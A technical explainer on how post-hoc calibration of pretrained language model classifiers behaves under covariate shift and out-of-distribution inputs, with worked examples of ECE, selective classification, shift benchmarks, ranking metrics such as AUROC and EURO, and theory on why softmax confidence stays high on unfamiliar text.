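# How post-hoc calibration of pre-trained language models holds up under covariate shift and out-of-distribution inputs

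## Softmax confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and that developers can reuse for other tasks. One common task is classification, where the model gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The classifier also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the probability that the label is correct.

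A language model's softmax confidence is often a poor estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. Post-hoc calibration methods adjust the confidence of a trained model, using labelled examples held back from training, so that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right about nine times in ten. This adjustment depends on later inputs resembling those examples, and they often don't. A robust method must keep high-confidence predictions accurate when the inputs change. It must also continue to accept a reasonable share of predictions on familiar data, because a method can avoid all errors by rejecting every prediction.

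### From a review to a confidence

Given the review "Slow to start, but the last hour is wonderful.", the model splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers. The output of the last layer is the final hidden state, $h$. Implementations differ in what they keep from it. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) proposes the SDM activation as a replacement for softmax. It joins the hidden state at the last token to the average over all tokens, which gives 6,144 numbers per review for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

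A linear layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, using $z = W^{T}h + b$, with learned weights $W$ and offsets $b$. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the margin is the difference between that logit and the second largest.

Say the review gets a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", a margin of 1.5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

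$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

Here $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, which add up to 9.04. The probability of "positive" is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82, and "negative" gets the remaining 0.18. The confidence is the larger of the two, so the model's output for this review is "positive, 0.82".

With two classes the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, and a confidence of 0.95 requires a margin of about 2.94. The confidence depends only on the margin, so a bizarre input whose logits are 2.94 apart gets the same 0.95 as an ordinary film review with that margin.

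### Calibration and its usual measure

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Similarly, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

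Nobody can check this condition exactly on a finite test set, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence inside that bin.

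Ten predictions are enough for a worked example. With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class is never below 0.5, so one bin covers 0.5 to 0.75 and the other covers 0.75 to 1.

- The lower bin holds four predictions, with confidences 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The mean is 0.60. Three are correct, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15.
- The upper bin holds six, with confidences 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97. The mean is 0.90. Four are correct, an accuracy of 0.67, so the gap is 0.23.

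Weighting by bin size gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The model is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, and the two errors add up because the formula takes absolute values. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, the errors partly cancel. Mean confidence is then 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so ECE drops to 8 points even though the model hasn't changed.

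This dependence on bins is one of the best-known complaints about ECE. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows the problem with using too many bins. With nine predictions, going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two or three of the others containing a single example each. Researchers have proposed several replacements, but most published comparisons still use ECE. For scale, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured an ECE of about 2 points for the language model RoBERTa on three tasks, with test data from the same source as the training data.

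### Adjusting confidence after training

Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers were poorly calibrated, with average confidence well above accuracy. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training keeps lowering the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one of their runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

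Post-hoc calibration leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits a correction to its outputs. Fitting the correction requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on, because accuracy on the training examples would greatly overstate accuracy on new ones. Histogram binning, a simple method that Guo and colleagues review, replaces each score with the fraction of correct predictions in its bin of the calibration set. If the ten predictions above were the calibration set, a new review with a raw confidence of 0.92 would receive a score of 0.67. Ten examples are far too few in practice, since one more correct answer in the upper bin would raise that score to 0.83. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, divides all logits by one fitted number before softmax.

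### Calibrated and useless

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets exactly half of its answers right. An oracle that assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one has an ECE of zero. An estimator that assigns 0.5, the base rate, to every answer also has an ECE of zero, although its scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

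An estimator that assigns 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has an ECE of 25 points, even though any cut-off between those values separates right from wrong perfectly. An estimator that ignores the answer can have a much lower ECE, and would then rank higher if ECE were the only measure.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate or varying its confidence usefully from one input to the next. In Pavlovic's example, a data set contains seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model that always outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Calibration constrains only the average accuracy over all predictions with a given confidence.

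### Accepting some predictions and rejecting others

People often use confidence to decide whether to accept a prediction. A selective classifier accepts predictions that meet a confidence rule and rejects the rest, perhaps passing those inputs to a human. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ predicts a label and $g$ equals 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to reject it. The simplest $g$ accepts whenever the largest softmax probability reaches a threshold. Performance is measured by the error rate among accepted predictions and by coverage, the fraction of inputs accepted.

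Raising the confidence threshold for accepting an input usually lowers the error rate among accepted inputs, but the classifier accepts fewer of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a procedure that picks the threshold for a chosen error rate, and tested it on an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With a target of 5% error, the classifier accepted 96% of test images. With a target of 1%, it accepted 79%, and 0.9% of those were wrong.

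A single accuracy figure for the accepted predictions can still hide a good deal. Suppose a classifier receives 200 reviews and accepts 124 of them, an accepted share of 62%:

| Accepted reviews | Predicted negative | Predicted positive | Class-conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 99 | 1 | 99 / 100 = 99% |
| Truly positive | 5 | 19 | 19 / 24 = 79% |
| **Prediction-conditional accuracy** | 99 / 104 = 95% | 19 / 20 = 95% | |

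Overall accuracy is 118 out of 124, or 95%. Someone who sees the output "positive" and wants to know how far to trust it needs the prediction-conditional accuracy, read down the columns, which is 95% for both outputs. Class-conditional accuracy, read along the rows, is lower for reviews that really are positive, since the classifier mislabels about one in five of those it accepts. These five mistakes barely lower the accuracy of the "predicted negative" column because it also contains 99 correct predictions.

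Schmaltz therefore requires both kinds of accuracy to reach a target, 0.95 in the experiments, for every class and every predicted label. A method could meet this requirement trivially by rejecting every prediction, so between two methods that meet it, Schmaltz prefers the one that rejects less. Schmaltz calls a method informative if it meets the target while still accepting a useful number of predictions.

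### How later data can differ

All the quantities above describe a model on particular data, so the same model can have a different ECE on different data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) makes this explicit by writing ECE with the distribution as a subscript.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies dataset shifts by which probabilities change. Let $X$ be the input text and $Y$ its correct label.

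**Covariate shift** changes the input distribution $P(X)$ but leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ the same. For example, a shop might train a sentiment classifier mostly on book reviews and later receive mostly electronics reviews. The mix of reviews changes, but people would still label any given review the same way.

**Label shift** changes $P(Y)$, the share of each class, but leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ unchanged. For example, after a bad product launch, positive reviews might fall from half of the total to a tenth but still read much as before. González and colleagues call this prior probability shift and list half a dozen other names for it in the literature.

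**Concept shift** changes $P(Y \mid X)$. The shop used to count three-star reviews as positive and now counts them as negative, so the same text has a new correct label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a harder example from toxic language detection, where some slurs are insults from one speaker and reclaimed terms from another, so the words alone may not determine the label.

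Label shift breaks calibration. Suppose the classes are balanced and 80% of the reviews that a model scores at 0.8 are positive, which is odds of 4 to 1. If positives fall to a tenth of all reviews, the odds shrink by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9. Only 31% of the reviews with that score are then positive, so a model that still outputs 0.8 for them is badly overconfident.

Covariate shift can break calibration because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average across inputs with the same confidence. If the model's probabilities were exactly right for every input, a new mix of inputs would do no harm. Suppose the model gives a group of reviews a confidence of 0.9, and it is 98% accurate on the half that are plain and 82% accurate on the half that are sarcastic. Its average accuracy is 90%, so it is calibrated on this group. If sarcastic reviews later make up 90% of the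 group, accuracy drops to about 84% while confidence stays at 0.9. González and colleagues add that kinds of input that were rare in training may become common later, and the classifier never had enough examples of them to learn good probabilities.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a text unlike anything in the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) mentions a dialogue system for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers. None of the system's labels fits the request, so no confidence in any of them is justified. The same paper reports little agreement on a formal definition of OOD, and the term often covers milder cases too. For example, the paper classes a move from film reviews to book reviews as OOD data of the "background shift" kind, which others would call covariate shift.

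### The assumption behind the adjustment

Guo and colleagues state that the methods they compare assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv's error guarantee likewise covers new inputs from the distribution that supplied the labelled sample. Both therefore assume that the calibration data represent future inputs.

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, needs exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain informally that exchangeability means that, given any collection of $N$ values, all $N!$ orders in which they could have appeared are equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that some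 dependent draws also satisfy this condition. For example, if we draw reviews without replacement from an archive of five positive and five negative ones, a positive first draw lowers the chance of a positive second draw from 5/10 to 4/9. The draws depend on each other, but all orders are equally likely.

Exchangeability is useful because it determines how likely each rank is. Suppose the same rule is used to score how unusual each of 99 calibration reviews and one new review looks. If the 100 reviews are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance that it looks the most unusual is exactly 1 in 100. A method can use this fact without knowing anything about the distribution or how good the model is. *WATCH* (2025) uses it to test whether exchangeability holds, counting an extreme rank for a new input as evidence that the data have shifted.

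Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note that exchangeability often fails when models are in use, for instance because the data drift over time. If the calibration reviews date from January and the new ones from June, their order carries information as soon as customers start writing about different products. Schmaltz adds that covariate and label shifts can be hard to foresee. New inputs also arrive without labels, so the operator of a classifier can't simply recompute its ECE to check whether January's adjustment still holds.

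## How the tests create shift and score robustness

Because new inputs arrive without labels, researchers test calibration under shift on labelled data picked or altered to differ from the training data. They often call these test sets covariate-shifted or out-of-distribution without distinguishing the two. Strictly, covariate shift means that any given input keeps the same correct label, but several popular test sets break this condition. On those sets, a model can lose accuracy for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliar text.

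| Training data | Shifted test data | Shifted items |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | MNLI | 4,907 |
| QQP (question pairs) | TwitterPPDB | 5,060 |
| SWAG (sentence endings) | HellaSWAG | 5,021 |
| Film reviews | SemEval-2017 tweets | 4,750 |
| QNLI, AG News, Emotion | The same texts with four kinds of noise | 5,465, 7,600 and 4,000 per noise level |
| SST-2, 20 Newsgroups | The same texts with character errors | 13,397 and 3,649 |
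| Templated true-or-false statements | Statements written by a language model | 245 |
| Film reviews, templated statements | Shuffled reviews, tweets and statements | 1,583, 4,750 and 245 |
| CLINC requests with 150 labels | Requests that fit none of the labels | 1,000 |

### Two datasets for one task

In one common design, researchers train and calibrate a model on one dataset and test it on another with the same labels. Desai and Durrett did this with three pairs of datasets and split each development set in half to get test data.

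The task in both SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In an invented example, the premise "A man plays guitar on a stage" entails the hypothesis "A man is making music". SNLI's text comes from image captions, while MNLI covers many genres of speech and writing. Because the task is the same, this pair is fairly close to strict covariate shift, as long as both groups of annotators applied the labels the same way.

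Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, reverse this pair, training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. They also train on film reviews from IMDb and test on 19,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp. Going from MNLI's many genres to SNLI's captions is probably easier than the reverse, so the two papers' results on "SNLI and MNLI" aren't interchangeable.

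The paraphrase pair isolates covariate shift less well because the meaning of the label changes along with the text, which is concept shift. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. TwitterPPDB, as Desai and Durrett describe it, counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link. "New bridge opens today" and "Finally, no more ferry queues" could both link to the same news story, and would then count as paraphrases although they don't mean the same thing.

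SWAG asks the model to pick the most plausible next sentence from four options, given the start of a description. For "She cracks two eggs into a bowl", the right answer might be "She beats them with a fork". HellaSWAG has the same format, but its creators selected items adversarially, to exploit statistical biases in pre-trained models. A person would judge the endings by the same standard in both, so the correct label for a given item hasn't changed. But cues that pointed to the right ending in SWAG often point to a wrong one in HellaSWAG. HellaSWAG is therefore closer to an attack than to the ordinary drift of customers' writing.

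Schmaltz trains and calibrates sentiment classifiers on 18,000 film reviews, then tests them on 1,583 reviews from the same source and 4,750 tweets from SemEval-2017, a public competition. Schmaltz drops the neutral tweets and balances the other two classes, which keeps the meaning of the labels and rules out label shift. This also makes the test easier than a real stream of tweets, which would include neutral ones that fit neither label. The prompt still introduces each tweet with "Here is a movie review."

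### Typing errors in measured doses

Researchers can also create shift by corrupting the test texts, which keeps the subject matter and class proportions fixed. This is hard to do with two separate datasets.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, built such a benchmark from three tasks. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, AG News sorts articles into four topics, and Emotion sorts tweets into six emotions. They applied four kinds of noise at five intensities. One Emotion tweet begins as follows:

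| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself |
| CharSwap | im feeIling quite sMda and sorry for myself |
| EDA | im feeling quite pitiful and gloomy for myself |
| WordNet | im look quite pitiful and no-count for myself |
| Embedding | im feeling rather pitiable and apologise for myself |

Only CharSwap produces text that looks mistyped. The other three mostly replace words with related ones, though the replacements are sometimes poor. Zhang and colleagues found that these three changed the model's outputs much less than CharSwap did.

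In *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, Gasparin and Detommaso (2024) use only character errors to create shift. They corrupt sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and forum posts (20 Newsgroups). Their "Random" noise inserts, deletes or swaps characters. At its highest level, "involved in creating the layered richness of the imagery" becomes "nivovled in Rneatinq the layered richness of the FimTager@y". Their "Keyboard Typo" noise replaces a character with a neighbouring key.

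The amount of noise depends on the chance that a word gets errors and the chance that each character in such a word changes. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of damaged characters, which for Random noise rises from 1% at level 1 to 24% at level 3. For keyboard noise, the share falls from 9% at level 3 (0.3 × 0.3) to 5% at level 4 (0.5 × 0.1). The paper's sample sentence has about 20 wrong characters at level 3 and 10 at level 4, so a plot over the five keyboard levels doesn't show steadily worsening text.

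A noisy text keeps the label of its clean original. If it has only a few typos, a reader can still recover the sentence and would give it the same label, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. Heavy noise may make the one word that conveyed the emotion unrecognisable. The copied label is then no longer clearly correct for the noisy text, and even an ideal classifier would make mistakes. Word replacement can cause the same problem even at low levels, since swapping or deleting a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

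### Statements written by a language model

For a true-or-false task, Schmaltz uses data that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they took true statements on five topics, including cities and animals, from reliable sources and made false ones by replacing part of a true one. For example, "Oslo is a city in Norway" might become "Oslo is a city in Peru". For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements and two people checked them.

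Schmaltz trains and calibrates on about 6,000 of these statements. A language model, OPT-6.7b, wrote the statements in the shifted test set. Each time, Azaria and Mitchell gave it a true statement that wasn't in the main dataset and had it write the next sentence. They removed responses that made no factual claim, and human annotators labelled the remaining 245.

The shift to generated statements is probably the cleanest covariate shift of the group, since who wrote a sentence doesn't affect whether it is true. It is also hard to notice, because the generated statements look like simple factual claims too, yet classifiers are less accurate on them.

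The test is small, though. Suppose a method accepts 29 of the 245 statements (12%) and gets them all right. A method whose true accuracy is only 95% would do that about 23% of the time. That probability drops below 5% only when the method accepts at least 59 statements without an error.

### Shuffled documents

Schmaltz also shuffles the words within each test document. This produces text unlike anything in the training data, and it guards against contamination, because the language model is unlikely to have seen the shuffled documents.

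For sentiment, each shuffled document keeps its original label. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" have opposite labels but contain the same words, so they can't be told apart once shuffled. Most reviews are longer and keep plenty of clues. An adaptor, a small network trained on the frozen internal representations of Phi-3.5-mini, classified 96% of the intact reviews correctly and 82% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling therefore weakens the evidence for many labels without destroying it, and rejecting every shuffled review would discard many correct predictions.

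Schmaltz labels all 245 shuffled statements false, because the prompt asks about statements that may contain errors and a scrambled sentence is an error of sorts. About half were true before shuffling. The training data contained no scrambled sentences, so the classifier never learned to count them as false. A classifier that answers "false" to everything would score 100% on this set, and the set has no statements labeled true, so it can't be used to measure accuracy on that class.

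### Requests with no correct label

CLINC tests what happens when no available label fits. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write requests for a digital assistant. The dataset has 22,500 requests that each fit one of 150 labels, called intents, and 1,200 that fit none, 1,000 of which are for testing. For example, one of the labels fits "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way", but none fits "Create a contact labeled mom".

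Earlier tests often took their OOD inputs from another dataset or from classes left out of training, which made the inputs easy to spot. Larson and colleagues wanted requests that a real user might make. Some were workers' failed attempts to write a request for one of the intents. Others came from prompts designed to produce out-of-scope requests, but only about 69% of the results were out of scope, so experts had to check them against all 150 intents.

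Out-of-scope requests have no correct label in the list, so they aren't a case of covariate shift, and the classifier should reject them all. BERT, an early pre-trained language model, labelled about 96% of in-scope requests correctly, but the best system in the comparison detected only 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

Papers published in 2026 still use CLINC. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope requests alongside 4,500 in-scope ones and notes that some earlier work discarded them, which removes the shift. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) adds two datasets with closely related labels, Banking77 (77 kinds of banking request) and StackOverflow (20 technical topics). It also re-splits every dataset 6:1:3. Larson and colleagues had put each worker's in-scope requests in the same split so that near-copies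 couldn't appear in both training and test data. Re-splitting loses that protection unless it also keeps each worker's requests together.

### How ECE can mislead after a shift

ECE weights each bin by its size, so a small group of badly wrong, highly confident predictions barely affects it. Suppose a classifier gives 960 of 1,000 shifted inputs a confidence of 0.60 and is right on 60% of them. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.97 and is right on half. The ECE is 0.04 × 0.47, or 1.9 points, about as low as RoBERTa's on familiar data. But a rule that accepts predictions with confidence above 0.95 would accept only those 40 and be wrong on half of them.

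ECE can also improve while the model gets worse. Zhang and colleagues tested BERT on Emotion with rising doses of CharSwap noise:

| Noise | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 84% | 9.9 |
| 20% | 68% | 22.0 |
| 30% | 52% | 29.1 |
| 40% | 37% | 32.1 |
| 50% | 31% | 30.1 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy falls by six points and ECE falls by two. If the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence fell from about 69% to about 61%. ECE improved even though the model made more mistakes, because confidence fell more than accuracy did.

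Desai and Durrett report a more extreme case on HellaSWAG. BERT's accuracy on the development half was 38%, against 79% on SWAG, where random guessing among four endings would give 25%. Its ECE was 2.2 points, slightly better than the 2.5 it had on SWAG. The model stayed calibrated because its average confidence fell along with its accuracy, but most of its answers were wrong.

On the test half of HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was 12.6. RoBERTa's accuracy was 59% on one half and 42% on the other. Accuracy should rarely differ by more than 3 points between two random halves of about 5,000 items each, so either the halves have different content or the figures come from different training runs. Either way, a single ECE for HellaSWAG is somewhat suspect.

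### A single bin, split by class

Schmaltz's accuracy requirement avoids the choice of bins because it covers only predictions whose confidence is at least the target α, which in effect form one bin from α to 1. With two classes and α = 0.95, a method must meet the requirement for four accuracies, two class-conditional and two prediction-conditional.

Splitting results by predicted label can reveal miscalibration that doesn't show in the overall figures, as in one row of Schmaltz's results. The row is for Mixtral, a larger language model, with a variational Bayesian last layer, which treats the weights of the classifier's final layer as uncertain. This method accepted roughly 12% of the tweets and was right on 96% of them. All accepted predictions have a confidence between 0.95 and 1, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy is at most about 4 points. But only 79% of the accepted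 tweets labelled negative really were negative, a gap of at least 16 points. These made up around 2% of all tweets, and the many correct "positive" predictions kept overall accuracy high.

The single-bin test is stricter than ECE about the predictions people would act on, but it leaves out predictions below α. It penalises underconfidence only through a lower accepted share. A method that accepts only three easy inputs may pass, so reports should give accuracy and accepted share together, for both familiar and shifted data. For example, the SDM estimator with Phi-3.5-mini was right on every tweet it accepted, but it accepted only about 1% of the tweets. It accepted 68% of ordinary film reviews, so it was at least informative on familiar data.

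Label shift can change the result too. Schmaltz's intact test sets are all split about evenly between the two classes, so passing on balanced tweets does not guarantee passing on a stream that is mostly complaints.

### Ranking instead of calibration

Some measures assess only whether confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues use the reversed pair proportion, the share of all ordered pairs of predictions in which a correct one has lower confidence than a wrong one. If four predictions have confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the one at 0.8 is wrong, the correct predictions at 0.7 and 0.6 both rank below it. Two of the 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs are then reversed, so the score is 0.125.

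A lower score is better, but the score depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a share $a$ of predictions is correct, a completely random ranking scores about $a(1-a)/2$, which is 0.045 at 90% accuracy and 0.125 at 50%. A model that makes more mistakes after a shift can therefore score worse even if its ranking is no worse.

Studies usually measure OOD detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). At each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random OOD one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

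High AUROC and precision-recall values can make a method look better than it is. In Gasparin and Detommaso's test on CLINC, BERT without any calibration had an AUROC of 96.2%, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of in-scope requests, it still accepted 13.6% of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones. The area under the precision-recall curve was 99.0%, but in-scope requests make up 82% of this test set, so a random ranking would score about 82%.

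AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration. If every familiar input gets a confidence of 0.52 and every OOD input gets 0.51, the AUROC is perfect even though the confidences are useless as probabilities. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so it left AUROC unchanged in the sentiment test.

That sentiment test also treats IMDb reviews as familiar and SST-2 sentences as OOD, although both are about films and have the same two labels. A classifier's AUROC therefore falls if it is confident on SST-2, even when it is correct. AUROC makes more sense on CLINC, where every accepted out-of-scope request is a mistake.

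### Scoring calibration and usefulness together

Subramani and colleagues propose a measure that rewards an estimator for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They call it expected utility renormalized by the oracle, or EURO. It starts from what each outcome is worth. Let $U_t$ be what someone gains by accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and $U_a$ the gain from rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it. If an answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it is the better choice when $p\,U_t > (1-p)\,U_a$, which rearranges to

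$$p > u, \qquad u = \frac{U_a}{U_t + U_a}.$$

A threshold of 0.9 thus means that catching a wrong answer is worth nine times as much as letting a right one through. EURO adds up these gains and divides by what an oracle, which accepts all right answers and rejects all wrong ones, would have earned:

$$\mathrm{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,A_{\text{right}} + u\,R_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

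Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the number of right answers accepted, $R_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number of wrong answers rejected, and the $N$ terms are the total numbers of right and wrong answers.

In the earlier example, the model gets half its answers right. An estimator that assigns 0.5 to every answer accepts everything when $u$ is below 0.5 and scores $1-u$. When $u is above 0.5, it rejects everything and scores $u$. Its average over all values of $u$ is 0.75. The estimator that assigns 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones is perfect when $u$ is between those values, and it averages 0.94. EURO therefore correctly ranks the second estimator higher, while ECE ranked the first higher.

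The same paper uses EURO to judge ACUTE, a method that estimates confidence from a language model's internal activations. ACUTE averages the activations at one layer over the words of an answer and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer is correct. On a tool-calling task, where the model must issue a correct command to another program, two baselines had a calibration error of 2 points on a smoothed version of ECE and an average EURO of 0.78. The best version of ACUTE had a higher calibration error, 6 points, but also a higher EURO, 0.88. Someone choosing by calibration error alone would have picked a baseline. On summaries of scientific papers, the methods had nearly the same EURO, at 0.77 and 0.78.

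EURO depends on the model's accuracy, which usually changes under shift. At a threshold of 0.9, an estimator that rejects everything scores 0.50 if the model is 90% accurate. If a shift lowers the model's accuracy to 50%, the same estimator scores 0.90. EURO is therefore suited to comparing estimators on the same answers, which is how Subramani and colleagues define it, and a rise or fall between familiar and shifted data means little by itself. EURO also pools all classes, so it could obscure the bad "negative" predictions in Schmaltz's tweet test, as overall accuracy does.

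## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar text

The hidden state can contain signs that an input is unfamiliar, but they affect softmax confidence only if they change the differences between logits. The last step of a two-class classifier reduces the thousands of numbers in the hidden state to a single difference between logits, so it can easily lose these signs.

### Two hidden states with the same logits

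Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, and the first two are the logits for "positive" and "negative". The states (2.0, 0.5, 0.3) and (2.0, 0.5, 9.0) then both give a confidence of 0.82. If the third number stayed between −1 and 1 for every training review, the second state is plainly unusual, but the output layer doesn't use the third number.

Real classifiers ignore many more directions than this. With two classes, the margin depends on a single direction, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The 6,144 numbers that Schmaltz takes from Phi-3.5-mini can vary in 6,143 other independent directions without changing the margin. *ViM* (2022) shows that ignored directions can help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a score based only on the angle between the hidden state and these directions separated pictures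 of textures from familiar images with an AUROC of 95.5%. It did better than the scores based on logits or softmax probabilities.

Researchers often explain the problem using two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the text itself, as with the review "Well, that was a film." Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having seen too little similar text. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from earlier papers, including several claims that softmax captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

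That claim is a little too strong for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They usually rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before the output layer. If we divide each of the two example states by its root mean square, the margins become 1.25 and 0.28, and the confidences 0.78 and 0.57. The large third number now shrinks the other two, which lowers the confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly into directions the output layer ignores and change the confidence through this rescaling. However, two states that still differ only in ignored directions after the rescaling get the same confidence.

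### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes almost certain of its answers far from the data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proof has three steps:

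1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region the differences between logits change linearly with $\alpha$, unless two classes have exactly the same linear part. The margin therefore grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

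Suppose the margin in the last region is $0.3\alpha - 1$. The confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 20$ and 0.99998 at $\alpha = 40$. Temperature scaling doesn't help. A temperature of 2 halves the margin, but the confidence at $\alpha = 40$ is still 0.996. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either.

Softmax alone does not keep confidence high on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink to zero with distance from stored training points. Far from all of these points, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives every class about the same probability.

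The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It applies even less to text, because a language model looks up each token in a fixed table. The values in that table can't be scaled up by changing the text, and an unusual review is a new combination of familiar entries.

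### What normalisation changes

The final normalisation is a second obstacle to carrying the theorem over. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give an explicit limit on the length of a normalised hidden state:

$$\|\mathrm{LN}(z)\| \le \|\gamma\|_\infty \sqrt{d} + \|\beta\|$$

Here LN is layer normalisation, $d$ is the number of entries in the state, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned scales and offsets, and $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest scale in absolute value. The logits are a linear function of this state, so they are bounded too.

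Transformers normalise inside each layer, but each layer adds its output to a running total, and a large value in that total can bypass all the inner normalisations. Only normalising the total just before the output layer guarantees the bound.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps its average output bounded for every input. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, with no residual connections that could bypass the normalisation. They also show that the training assumption is necessary, because some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

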